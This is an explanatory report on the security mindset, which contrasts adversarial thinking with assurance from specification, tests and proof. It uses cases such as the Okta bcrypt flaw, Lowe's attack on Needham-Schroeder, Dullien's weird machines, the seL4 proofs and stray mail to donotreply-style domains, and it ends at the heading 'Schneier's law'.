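# The security mindset: adversarial thinking about systems compared with assurance by design intent

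## Systems, adversaries and what a security claim says

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, and which beliefs about the system might be false. The phrase comes from computer security, but people now apply it well beyond computers. It contrasts with a more familiar argument, which this report calls "assurance by design intent", that a system is secure because its makers specified, built and tested it to do only what they wanted. Engineers argue in much the same way that bridges are safe, with good results. The disagreement is over how much such an argument is worth when someone is trying to make the system fail.

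### The vocabulary, on one login

A website that holds people's private messages might use a password login. A visitor types a username and password, and the server compares them with its records and either opens the account or refuses access.

The *system* includes more than the program that makes the comparison. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together exhibit behaviour the individual parts do not. Those parts include people, procedures and facilities as well as hardware, software and data. The login system therefore includes the employee who resets forgotten passwords over the telephone and the disk that holds last night's backup. An *asset* is anything the owner would mind losing. The messages are assets, and so are the passwords, because people reuse them elsewhere.

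An *adversary* is someone who chooses inputs and circumstances in order to make the system fail. The word carries no moral judgement. In their MIT textbook *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) include thieves, blackmailers, people who break in for fun, and testers hired by the company itself. They single out insiders, legitimate users who abuse their own permissions, because their actions look just like legitimate ones.

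A *threat model* describes what the owner is protecting, from whom, and what that adversary can do and see. A simple one for the login might assume a stranger on the internet who can send any username and password as often as she likes, but who sees only the page that comes back. A more demanding one assumes that she also has a copy of the server's password file. If that file holds the passwords in readable form, the login may be secure under the first model but not the second, so calling it secure means very little without a threat model.

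A *specification* states what the system must do, precisely enough that someone can test the system against it or prove the system correct. For the login, it might require the system to open the account if and only if the password matches the record for that username.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets an adversary bring about an outcome the owner wanted to rule out. In 2024 Okta, a company that handles logins for other companies, found one in its own code. According to Okta (2024), the service stored a record of earlier successful logins to use when it could not reach the customer's own directory of users. To make that record, the code joined a user identifier, the username and the password, and ran the result through bcrypt, a hash function (a procedure that turns data into a short fingerprint). If the username had 52 characters or more, a visitor could log in with the username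 alone, provided that the account had no second login factor, the user had logged in before, and the service checked the stored record first, for instance because the directory was down. The likely reason is that bcrypt uses only the first 72 bytes of its input, so a long username pushed the password past that limit. Okta did not intend this behavior, and a tester who tried right and wrong passwords with usernames of ordinary length would not have found it.

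The last term is *attack surface*, which NIST defines as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or extract data from it. On the website, these include the login form, the forgotten-password link and the help-desk telephone. Extraction is easy to overlook because it doesn't require breaking in. If the error message for an unknown username differs from the one for a wrong password, a stranger can find out who has an account without logging in.

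According to Bishop's textbook, computer security rests on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the messages without permission. Integrity means that nobody changes the messages or the password records without permission. Availability means that people with permission can get in when they need to. Saltzer and Kaashoek similarly sort threats into unauthorized release, modification and denial of use, and note that an adversary can deny use without being able to read or alter anything. Protecting one property can also weaken another. For example, locking an account after five wrong passwords protects Alice's messages from someone trying to guess her password, but it also lets anyone who knows her username lock her out by entering five wrong passwords.

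### Accidents and opponents

Safety is protection against accidents, while security is protection against someone who chooses the circumstances. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote that reliable software has to work on Murphy's computer, where random errors and mistakes occur. Secure software has to work on Satan's computer, where an intelligent opponent keeps trying to cause the worst possible failure at the worst possible time. Schneier took the phrase "Satan's computer" from a paper by Anderson and Roger Needham.

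The difference is partly malice and partly probability. Suppose that a login accepts usernames of twenty printable characters, and that a bug makes exactly one of them open the administrator's account. With 95 printable characters, there are 95<sup>20</sup> possible usernames, about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup>. An automatic tester that tried a billion random strings a second would almost certainly not find the bad one within the present age of the universe, and neither would customers who mistype their names. A safety engineer could reasonably ignore such an improbable accident. But an adversary who has read the source code may enter the string on her first attempt. How often a failure occurs in ordinary use is therefore a very poor guide to how often it occurs when somebody is looking for it.

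Not everyone distinguishes security from safety. NIST defines security as freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences, which covers burst pipes as well as burglary. NIST deliberately matched this wording to a prevailing definition of safety, and cites Anderson's remark that nobody can have safety without security now that every kind of device has a network connection. The broad definition is sensible for someone who has to protect a power plant, but the narrower usage, which covers only adversaries, is more helpful for judging arguments. Good evidence that a system is protected against accidents, such as years of trouble-free running, can be nearly worthless as evidence that it can withstand an adversary.

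### A claim about every input

"This login is secure" looks like the same sort of statement as "this login is fast", which anyone with a stopwatch can check. In fact it is a claim that no input and no circumstance within the threat model leads to the bad outcome. Write *A* for the set of things the adversary can do under the threat model, *C* for the set of circumstances in which she can do them, and *B* for the set of bad outcomes. Then the claim is

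$$\forall a \in A,\ \forall c \in C:\quad \text{outcome}(a, c) \notin B.$$

This claim is a universal negative, so a single pair (*a*, *c*) whose outcome lies in *B* refutes it. In the Okta case, *a* was a login attempt with a very long username, and *c* was a moment when the service fell back on its stored record. The formula needs *c* because the same attempt would have failed whenever the customer's directory handled the login.

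Saltzer and Kaashoek call security a negative goal, and they illustrate the difficulty with a file. "Alice can read file x" is a positive goal. The designer can ask Alice to try, and she will complain if she can't. "Lucifer cannot read file x" requires the designer to check every way Lucifer might read it, including by first changing the rules about who may read it. If the designer misses one, Lucifer has no reason to report it. Saltzer and Kaashoek compare the problem to showing that a species of woodpecker is extinct, which would take a search of the whole world, though a single live bird would disprove it. They also describe the problem as a graph, with a node for each state the system can be in and an arrow for each possible step between states. The defender has to cut every path from the present state to the bad one, while the adversary needs only one open path.

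A record of trouble-free operation does not prove that a system is secure. In March 2015 a programmer introduced a flaw into the telnet server of GNU InetUtils, a free package of network tools. The server lets people log in to a machine remotely, and the flaw let anyone who supplied a particular value as the username take full control of the machine without authentication. According to Paganini (2026), in *11-Year-Old critical telnetd flaw found in GNU InetUtils (CVE-2026-24061)*, the flaw went unnoticed for nearly 11 years. The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. Throughout that time, an administrator could have truthfully said that the server had given no trouble, even though it was open to attack.

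Cormac Herley (2016) makes the point in general form in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Someone might predict that a certain six-character bank password will be guessed. A correct guess would confirm the prediction, but however long the password goes unguessed, the prediction could still come true, because it set no date. Nobody can therefore ever observe that a password is secure. Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, though only about 309 million such passwords exist. The password may have been good enough, or nobody may have bothered to attack it. A long record without incident is useful evidence if capable people spent that time trying to get in, but the length of the record adds little by itself.

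If a system is simple enough, a mathematician can prove what observation can't establish, that nothing in *A* leads to anything in *B*. Such a proof starts from assumptions about the adversary, which Herley divides into two sorts. Some are about what she can't do, for example that a certain computation would take her too long. The first successful attack will reveal if one of these is false. Others are about what she can do, for example that she has obtained the file of password records. Nothing will ever reveal that an assumption of this sort is false, so the owner will keep paying for a defence against an attack that could not have happened. The adversary can also do something the threat model doesn't cover, such as telephone the help desk. A proof about the login form is then still valid but of little use.

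No observation can refute the claim that a login is insecure unless its passwords have at least twelve characters, because someone would have to observe that a login with shorter passwords was secure. New attacks, real or conjectured, can always justify another precaution, but no event can show that a precaution is unnecessary. Herley complains that the field therefore accumulates advice and has no method for ranking or discarding it. Critics therefore need to produce the input that breaks a system, or at least a believable path to it, before calling the system broken. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve by meeting counterexamples, drawing on Karl Popper's view that scientific theories improve through attempts to falsify them and Imre Lakatos's similar view of mathematical theorems.

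### Two accounts of the mindset, and what they oppose

The best-known description of the security mindset is Schneier's short essay *The Security Mindset*, which he posted on his blog on 25 March 2008 after it had appeared on Wired.com. It contrasts thinking about how to make things work with thinking about how to make them fail. The 2001 foreword already contains the idea. It is uncertain whether Schneier coined the phrase. *Security Mindset*, an entry by abramdemski on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls him at least an outspoken advocate of it and leaves the origin open.

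Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the term nine years later in two fictional dialogues between a security professional and a philanthropist. MIRI published them as *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In the first, Yudkowsky makes the counting argument above with far larger numbers, credits Schneier, and divides his term in two. The easier half, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each of them, while the harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

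Assurance by design intent has no founding essay, but systems engineers have stated its ideal. SEBoK's *System Security*, an article in an online reference work for the profession, calls for systems with "intended and only intended behaviors", and NIST's handbook has nearly the same phrase. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007), not to be confused with Schneier, asks that a trustworthy system do everything its users expect and nothing they don't, and that there be a compelling basis for believing it does. SEBoK's "only" and Schneider's "nothing" both express the universal negative again, so the two sides want the same property and differ over what would support a claim to have it. Assurance by design intent means arguing from the specification, the construction and the tests to the conclusion that the system does only what its makers wanted. Adversarial thinking means starting with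 an outcome the makers wanted to exclude and looking for an input, a circumstance or a mistaken belief that would lead to it.

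## Assurance by design intent

"Assurance by design intent" is a descriptive label, not a name that engineers give to their own reasoning. It covers everything from a manager's remark that her team built the login to keep strangers out to a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. The 2017 dialogue from MIRI opens with an informal version. Amber, the philanthropist, says that people who build operating systems surely don't want to admit unauthorized users, just as they don't want crashes, and she wonders why security needs to be a subject of its own. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

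1. The specification captures everything that matters.
2. The system meets the specification.
3. The environment behaves as the designers assumed.
4. The tests represent the way people will use the system.

The conclusion is that the system is secure.

The premises about the specification, the system and the environment are enough to establish the conclusion. Let *S* be the set of outcomes that the specification permits, and let *E* be the set of action-and-circumstance pairs that the designers assumed could occur. As before, *A* is what the adversary can do, *C* is the set of circumstances, and *B* is the set of bad outcomes. The three premises are then

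$$S \cap B = \varnothing, \qquad \forall (a,c) \in E:\ \text{outcome}(a,c) \in S, \qquad A \times C \subseteq E.$$

If all three premises hold, nothing in *A* leads to anything in *B*, which is the security claim. The reasoning is valid, so a successful attack always refutes at least one premise. The premise about tests plays a supporting role, because engineers who can't prove that the system meets its specification infer it from the inputs they tried.

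A premise can also fail when nobody is attacking, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case missed a fatal fire hazard. An adversary increases the danger because she searches for false premises.

### Clean tests and untried inputs

Most software has not been proved correct, so the case for it rests largely on tests. Yudkowsky answers Amber by counting the inputs that tests leave out. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, which allows 2<sup>8000</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>2400</sup>, different inputs. Suppose 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the program do something its designer didn't intend. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10<sup>2300</sup>, so random testing will never find the problem. A machine that had tried a billion random inputs every second since the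 Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the expected number of bad ones among them would be about 4 × 10<sup>−2274</sup>.

A person who understands the program doesn't sample inputs at random. Someone who knew how Okta's code built its stored records, for example, could have tried long usernames first. Yudkowsky adds that systematic selection for unusual states matters even without malice, because the program then enters them far more often than it would by chance.

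Statisticians have a rule for what failure-free tests do establish, and it helps to see exactly where it stops working. Suppose that engineers draw *n* test inputs independently from the same mix that real users send, and that none of them causes a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

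because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With any higher failure rate, a clean run would have had less than one chance in twenty. So 3,000 clean logins support the claim that fewer than about one login in 1,000 will fail, and three million support a limit of one in a million. This is good evidence about accidents, and it gets better as the tests accumulate.

The rule lapses when an adversary picks the inputs, because *p* is an average. Write *D*(*x*) for the probability that a user sends input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if that input causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Then

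$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x), \qquad\text{whereas the adversary cares about}\qquad \max_x f(x).$$

The maximum is 1 if even one bad input exists, however rarely users send it. In Yudkowsky's example, 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> clean tests would put the failure rate below about 7 × 10<sup>−27</sup>. That bound would be correct even though 10<sup>100</sup> inputs would still break the program.

The average remains informative if the designer can make the adversary's choice no better than a random draw. When a machine picks a password uniformly from a very large set, someone who knows everything else about the login still has to guess, with the same chance per guess as anyone else. Good cryptography aims for this. But the designer has to establish it by argument, because a system can pass tests on ordinary inputs whether or not it has this property.

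### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

A protocol of three short messages shows how the premises about the specification and the environment can fail even when every computer does what its designers wanted. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) proposed ways for two parties on a network to check that they are talking to each other and not to an impostor. One of these uses public-key encryption. Each party has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that party, and a secret key, which only that party has, to decrypt them.

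Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could put a computer on every communication path, and so could alter, copy, replay or invent messages. They called this the only safe view for a designer to take. They also assumed that nobody could find the keys by exhaustive search, and that each party had a secure computer to work on.

Four of the full protocol's seven messages only fetch public keys from a server. The other three carry out the authentication. The notation {*X*}<sub>Bob</sub> means a message *X* encrypted with Bob's public key. *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob respectively generate for a single run of the protocol.

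1. Alice → Bob: {*N*<sub>A</sub>, Alice}<sub>Bob</sub>
2. Bob → Alice: {*N*<sub>A</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub>}<sub>Alice</sub>
3. Alice → Bob: {*N*<sub>B</sub>}<sub>Bob</sub>

When Alice gets her number back, she reasons that only Bob could have decrypted it, so he must be there. Bob reasons the same way about Alice when he gets his number back, and both inferences look sound.

In 1990 Burrows, Abadi and Needham largely agreed, based on a formal analysis. *A Logic of Authentication* sets out their rules for deriving what each party may believe after each message. One rule covers a key that Alice believes she shares only with Bob. If she receives a message encrypted with that key, and did not send it herself, she may conclude that Bob once sent it. If she also believes the message is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current run of the protocol, she may conclude that Bob still believes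 its contents.

Burrows and colleagues found one weakness, which is that Alice and Bob must each assume that the server's message with the other's public key is fresh, so an intruder could replay an old key that he had compromised. They suggested adding timestamps. Otherwise, they derived what the designers wanted, that each party ends up knowing the other's public key and holding a secret that he believes the other will accept as known only to the two of them. From then on, they can "transfer data or other keys securely."

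Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, broke the protocol five years later. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, let the intruder be an ordinary user of the network, someone with whom Alice might have business of her own. Call him Mallory. The attack begins when Alice opens a session with him, and it weaves together two runs of the protocol:

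1. Alice → Mallory: {*N*<sub>A</sub>, Alice}<sub>Mallory</sub>
2. Mallory, posing as Alice → Bob: {*N*<sub>A</sub>, Alice}<sub>Bob</sub>
3. Bob → Alice, but Mallory intercepts it: {*N*<sub>A</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub>}<sub>Alice</sub>
4. Mallory → Alice: {*N*<sub>A</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub>}<sub>Alice</sub>
5. Alice → Mallory: {*N*<sub>B</sub>}<sub>Mallory</sub>
6. Mallory, posing as Alice → Bob: {*N*<sub>B</sub>}<sub>Bob</sub>

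Mallory can't read Bob's reply in step 3, because Bob encrypted it for Alice, so Mallory forwards it to her. It has the form she expects from Mallory at that point, so she follows the protocol, decrypting it and sending back the second number, encrypted so that Mallory can read it. Mallory passes this number to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice, though she has never tried to contact him. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Mallory can now include both numbers in a message asking Bob to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Mallory's.

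The protocol failed because it relied on an assumption about its environment, that the people with whom Alice opens sessions are honest. Nobody broke the encryption or found a software bug. The 1978 paper does not state this assumption. Burrows and colleagues came closer, since they mention in their introduction that they make no attempt to deal with an untrustworthy party to the protocol, but they don't repeat this in their favourable conclusion many pages later.

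The formal analysis had a second gap, between the messages and the specification of what they meant. Before applying their rules, Burrows and colleagues had to rewrite each message as a statement of its sender's beliefs. Bob's reply is two numbers, but they rewrote it to state that the second number was a secret between Alice and Bob. They acknowledged that the real messages don't contain such beliefs, but defended adding them by arguing that nobody would send the messages without holding the beliefs. Mallory exploits the absence of what the rewriting added. Bob's real reply doesn't contain his name, so Alice can mistake it for Mallory's.

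Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, which becomes {*N*<sub>A</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub>, Bob}<sub>Alice</sub>. Alice, who is expecting a reply from Mallory, then sees Bob's name and stops.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, a later paper by Lowe, showed that software can find the attack. FDR is a model checker, a program that checks every sequence of events a small system allows against a specification. Lowe's system had one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who could intercept, replay and compose messages and also take part as a normal user. The specification required that Bob complete a session with Alice only if Alice had started one with Bob. FDR found the attack sequence described above. It found no attack on the repaired version of the same small system, and Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an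 attack on the small one. He remarked that the protocol had stood for 17 years and called the proof in the earlier logic incorrect.

Later proofs went further, though each still has premises. Paulson (1997), in *Mechanized proofs of security protocols*, spent about 30 hours studying both the flawed and the repaired protocol with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. These proofs assumed perfect encryption, which nobody can break without the key. More than a decade after the repair, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, objected that earlier proofs of the repaired protocol rested on unfounded abstractions from cryptography, and offered a proof that holds for real encryption schemes.

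A defender of the original designers could reply that they never promised to handle someone like Mallory. Anderson and Bond make this point in *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation* about a different weakness, in another protocol from the 1978 paper. They say it was not necessarily an attack, because the inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. The reply is fair to the inventors but doesn't help anyone who relied on the protocol, because real insiders, such as a bank's customers, include some dishonest people.

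Anderson and Bond also describe a specification that lacked a similar link. Many banks used to encrypt each customer's PIN and write it on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could give a limited service when the network was down. The encryption hid the PINs, but nobody had required that it also tie each PIN to its account number. A thief discovered that he could make a card with his own encrypted PIN and somebody else's account number, and he used this to steal a lot of money.

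Larger systems leave more room for such omissions. Anderson and Needham observe in *Programming Satan's Computer* that people routinely find bugs in protocols of two to five messages, years after the protocols were published. The security hardware that banks use to protect their keys may offer 30 to 500 functions, according to Anderson and Bond, and two harmless functions can combine into a harmful one. One such device computed a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a special key, and released the PIN only in encrypted form. Another function encrypted communication keys for cash machines. The device didn't distinguish between the two sorts of key, so an attacker could submit an account number, claim that it was a communication key, and have the device encrypt it with the PIN key. The result was the value from which the bank derived the PIN, even though each function had worked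 as described.

### Weird machines

Even if the specification is complete and the environment is as the designers expected, the program still has to meet the specification. A small departure from it can give an adversary far more power than the size of the error suggests. People who write exploits explain this with the idea of a *weird machine*. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, a page on the history of the term, describes exploitation as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with crafted inputs. Thomas Dullien turned this informal knowledge into definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017).

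Dullien starts with the *intended machine*, the states and transitions the programmer has in mind. For a login, the states might be "waiting", "checking" and "open". No such machine exists in hardware, so the programmer writes software that imitates it on a general-purpose computer, which has vastly more states. Some of the computer's states correspond to intended ones. Others are transitory, and the computer passes through them harmlessly between one intended state and the next. The rest are *weird states*, which have no meaning in the programmer's design. A programming mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program can put the computer into one.

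A computer in a weird state usually keeps running, and it applies the steps that the programmer wrote for valid states to data that those steps were never meant to handle. The adversary's inputs decide which steps run and in what order, so they act as a program for an unintended computer, called a weird machine. Dullien defines exploitation as steering the program to a suitable valid state, pushing it into a weird state, and then sending inputs that make the weird machine violate a security property.

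Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, a password and a secret. Anyone who submits the right password gets the secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords are 32 bits long, and the security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. Dullien wrote two versions. One keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches the whole array every time. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each record holds a password, a secret and a pointer to the next record. He then gave the attacker an unrealistically strong power. She may pause the program once, at any moment she chooses, and flip a single bit of its memory outside a few protected cells.

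An attacker can defeat the version with linked lists by flipping one bit. She first stores and retrieves pairs until a record of her own sits directly in front of the defender's. She then flips a bit in a pointer so that it points one cell too far along. The program now treats her secret as a password, her pointer as a secret, and the defender's password as a pointer. When she submits her own secret, the program accepts it and releases those three cells, which overwrites the defender's password with the number 12. She submits 12 and receives the defender's secret. She has used the functions for storing and retrieving her own secrets to read someone else's, although the server has no function for doing that.

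The plain array withstands the same attacker. Dullien proved that anything the attacker achieves with the bit flip, she could achieve without it by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, a negligible advantage when there are over four billion possible passwords. The proof assumes that the array version is secure when nobody tampers with memory. Both versions imitate the same intended machine, so tests that compare their answers with the specification would not distinguish them. They differ in what they can do once they have left the specification, and a designer who thinks only about intended behaviour has no reason to examine that.

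Dullien argues that even experts often misjudge whether a flaw can be exploited, and he lists memory errors that much of the field was convinced were harmless until somebody exploited them. He adds that complexity makes the judgement harder and gives the attacker more instructions to work with. But the array example shows that a designer can sometimes prove that a program resists a very powerful attacker.

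### The seL4 proof

Assurance by design intent is strongest when it rests on proof, because a proof, unlike any set of tests, can cover every input at once. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) call complete formal verification the only known way to guarantee that a system has no programming errors.

They made the claim when they announced a proof about seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs can communicate. Everything else runs on top of it with fewer powers. A mistake in the core can undermine every program above it, so the core is the natural place to start verification. Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* notes that people had been trying to verify operating systems since the 1970s. The announcement slides, *seL4 Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), summarize the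 result as one microkernel, 8,700 lines of C, and no bugs, with an asterisk that leads to the words "conditions apply."

The team proved *functional correctness*, which means that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel permits. The proof covers every input and every state that the kernel can reach, so it does not depend on how well tests represent real use. If the proof's assumptions hold, no mistake in the C code can make the kernel violate its specification and enter a weird state. A computer checked each step of the proof, which removes the risk that a person overlooked a gap.

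The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, was correct. Later work removed that assumption for some processors. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the kernel's binary code matches the C, and proofs that the kernel enforces access rules and controls the flow of information. The last two proofs also support the premise about the specification, because they show that the specified behaviour has security properties people want.

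The remaining assumptions are public. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and they include the following:

| Subject | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a consistent state |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
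| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, so that they don't affect the kernel's behaviour |
| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they don't misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel |
| Information channels (confidentiality proof only) | The hardware model includes every relevant one |

The Foundation argues that such a list is an advantage because someone who wants to trust the kernel only has to examine a few specific, comprehensible pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is a good argument, since a reviewer can take the entries one at a time and ask whether an adversary could make them false. For example, the Foundation says that if the machine has a network card that writes directly to memory, the card's driver needs verification too.

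Two of the entries matter especially when there is an adversary. The Foundation illustrates the hardware assumption with a rare accident, a cosmic ray that changes a random bit of memory. But Dullien cites Rowhammer, a hardware flaw that attackers have learned to exploit, which lets a program flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The Foundation knows that the assumption about information channels is false. The model leaves out timing, so the proof that secrets don't leak holds only for the channels the model includes. Functional correctness doesn't fill the gap, because a program can compute the right answers while the time it takes depends on a secret. Evaluators have certified products that later turned out to leak in this way.

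The list also depends on the team's judgement. The proof starts from first principles for most of the kernel, but the team had to work out which conditions were necessary for the way the kernel accesses its own memory. The team proved those conditions and the computer checked the proofs, but the proofs do not show that the set of conditions is complete. The Foundation tells readers that they have to trust the team on this point.

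## Schneier's account of how things can be made to fail

In his 2008 essay, Schneier makes his case with short stories, some of which don't involve computers. One is about the ant farm, a toy that Uncle Milton Industries has sold since 1956. The box contains no ants, so the buyer writes an address on a card and the company mails a tube of live ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could be mailed. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send them to anyone he named.

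Schneier's remark combines three steps. He notices the company's assumption that people will write their own address on the card. He then inverts the company's goal of sending ants to people who ordered them, and sees that writing someone else's address on the card would send ants to a person who didn't. The last step is to ask what follows, which in this case is little. One reader pointed out that the tube holds workers but no queen. Another found that Amazon would deliver 1,500 live ladybugs for $10, and Schneier replied that ordering the ladybugs requires a credit card number, while the ants can be sent completely anonymously.

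The same steps reveal a more serious flaw in SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to its owner. The owner paints it on her valuables so that she can later prove they are hers. Schneier's idea was to paint his own SmartWater on somebody else's valuables and call the police. The product depends on people marking only what they own, but the mark shows whose liquid is on an item, not who owns the item. The banks that encrypted PINs without tying them to account numbers left a similar gap.

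The third story comes from a student on a computer security course at the University of Washington, who collected her car from a dealer after a service by giving only her last name. Most owners would be pleased that it was so easy, but she wondered whether anyone who knew a customer's last name could get a car. She then considered how a thief might do it and whether the dealer's lax procedure made sense despite the risk.

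Schneier is curious about that last question, including whether the dealer would be liable and whether its insurance would cover the loss, but he sets it aside as "domain expertise". He cares more about noticing the security arrangement and questioning it. This separation is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that finding a weakness shows it should be fixed. The student found a way to steal a car, but she did not establish that the dealer ought to change anything, because that depends on how often thieves try it, what the insurer pays, and how many customers would resent being asked for identification.

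The distinction also weakens one of Schneier's larger claims. He writes that the lack of a security mindset explains much of the bad security in voting machines, payment cards, medical devices and internet protocols, because their designers were too busy making things work to notice how they might fail. He offers no evidence for this, and the dealer example suggests another explanation. Some designers may have noticed weaknesses but decided that fixing them would cost more than it saved, or that someone else would bear the loss.

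### Harmless failures

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Schneier in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Felten acknowledges that the tube of ants in Schneier's story does hardly any harm, but he thinks someone with the security mindset will still be irritated by the anomaly and remember it in case it becomes relevant later. He calls cases like this, where an adversary can cause an odd outcome that does no direct damage, "harmless failures". Not all of them lead to trouble, but a clever adversary can often combine several into something dangerous.

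Sometimes attackers can make a system fail just by repeating an ordinary request. In October 2025 they did with email roughly what Schneier had imagined doing with ants. Zendesk runs help desks for other companies, many of which let it send an acknowledgement to whatever address a support request gave, without checking that the request came from there. *Email Bombs Exploit Lax Authentication in Zendesk* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025) reports that attackers used this to send KrebsOnSecurity's own inbox thousands of notifications in rapid succession, under the names of Zendesk customers such as Discord, Tinder and The Washington Post. Although one unwanted acknowledgement is only a nuisance, thousands can bury the messages that the victim needs to read.

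Felten's own example is donotreply.com. Companies that send automatic emails, such as notices of flight delays, often don't want answers, so they put a made-up address in the "From" field. Many used an address at donotreply.com, a domain owned by Chet Faliszek, a programmer in Seattle. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008) reports that he had bought it in 2000 for fun. Some customers replied despite the address, and their replies went to him. When a company's message couldn't be delivered, a mail server sent a notice to the apparent sender, sometimes with a copy of the original, so Faliszek received confidential messages even when nobody had replied.

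Brian Krebs, then at The Washington Post, reported in *They Told You Not To Reply* (2008) that Faliszek was getting millions of stray emails a week. Most came because spammers used his domain as a false return address. Others came from people who couldn't get their new grill to work, sometimes with a photograph of it. Yardville National Bank in New Jersey had sent him more than 200 reports listing every computer it owned that lacked the latest security fixes, some with graphs of the ten most vulnerable systems. Capital One's customers wrote to him about their accounts. Felten adds that the returned mail included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

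Faliszek posted the most entertaining emails on his blog and took them down if the sender showed proof of a donation to an animal charity. According to Consumerist's *The Man Who Owns DoNotReply.com Knows All The Secrets Of The World* (2008), he had mostly stopped warning companies because they kept threatening to sue him for having their documents. He had received the emails without attacking anyone, and a criminal could have bought the same domain and received the same mail.

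Felten sees two ways in which the companies could have avoided this:

- They could have thought carefully about what mail might go to donotreply.com, and realized that some of it was dangerous.
- They could have decided that the failure looked harmless but that no good could come of it, and removed it anyway.

Felten argues that removing the anomaly always protects a company, while thinking the danger through protects it only if its staff are clever enough to foresee the returned bank statements. He concludes that designers shouldn't rely much on their own cleverness, since somebody else is surely cleverer and more motivated. Yudkowsky later used the same case in an argument of his own.

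Later events have supported the case for removal. In 2026 Cory Solovewicz, a security researcher who owns noreply.net, disclosed that the domain had received more than 400,000 messages, with over 28,000 attachments, in a year and a half, according to Digital Trends' *This bizarre email flaw is leaking corporate secrets* (2026). Another researcher, Mike Sheward, bought deleteduser.com for about $15 and received mail from three organizations within an hour. His later mail included thousands of surveillance-camera images from a company that uses AI to monitor industrial safety, according to Xakep's *Исследователь купил домен noreply.net и получает сотни тысяч писем* (2026), a Russian account of the research. One suspected cause is software that overwrites a former user's email address with a placeholder instead of fully deleting the account, a route that someone could have missed even after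 reading every article about donotreply.com in 2008.

Spam Resource's *no reply not your domain yes problem* (2026) describes how an adversary could go further. Its author owns a similar domain, one that people often type into web forms when they don't want to give their real address, and he sees more than 600 attempted deliveries a day. Each step in the attack looks minor:

1. A user signs up to a shop with a fake address at the domain.
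2. The shop opens the account without checking that the user can read mail there.
3. The owner of the domain sees the shop's welcome message and asks for a password reset.
4. The shop sends the reset link to the domain's owner, who now controls the account and can spend from the stored credit card.

The author believes that criminals are almost certainly doing this already, though he doesn't give a case.

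Felten's advice is easy to follow here because the repair takes almost no effort. A company can use an address at its own domain, or one ending in ".invalid", which the internet's naming rules reserve so that nobody can register it. Other anomalies are harder to remove. A reader of Felten's post pointed out that an ant farm may sit in a shop for years, so ants packed in the box would die, and the company has a good reason to mail them later. It could demand proof that each address belongs to the buyer, but that seems a lot of trouble to prevent a few unwanted ants. Designers who removed every harmless failure, however difficult the repair, would also be open to Herley's complaint that security precautions accumulate and are never discarded. The advice works best as a default, which a designer can override when the repair is difficult and she has a specific argument that the anomaly can't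 contribute to anything worse.

Another reader doubted that the companies had noticed the anomaly at all, as Felten supposed they had. He thought they had assumed nobody would reply and never considered what would happen if someone did. If he is right, neither remedy would help, because a company can't assess or remove an anomaly it hasn't noticed.

### Schneier's law

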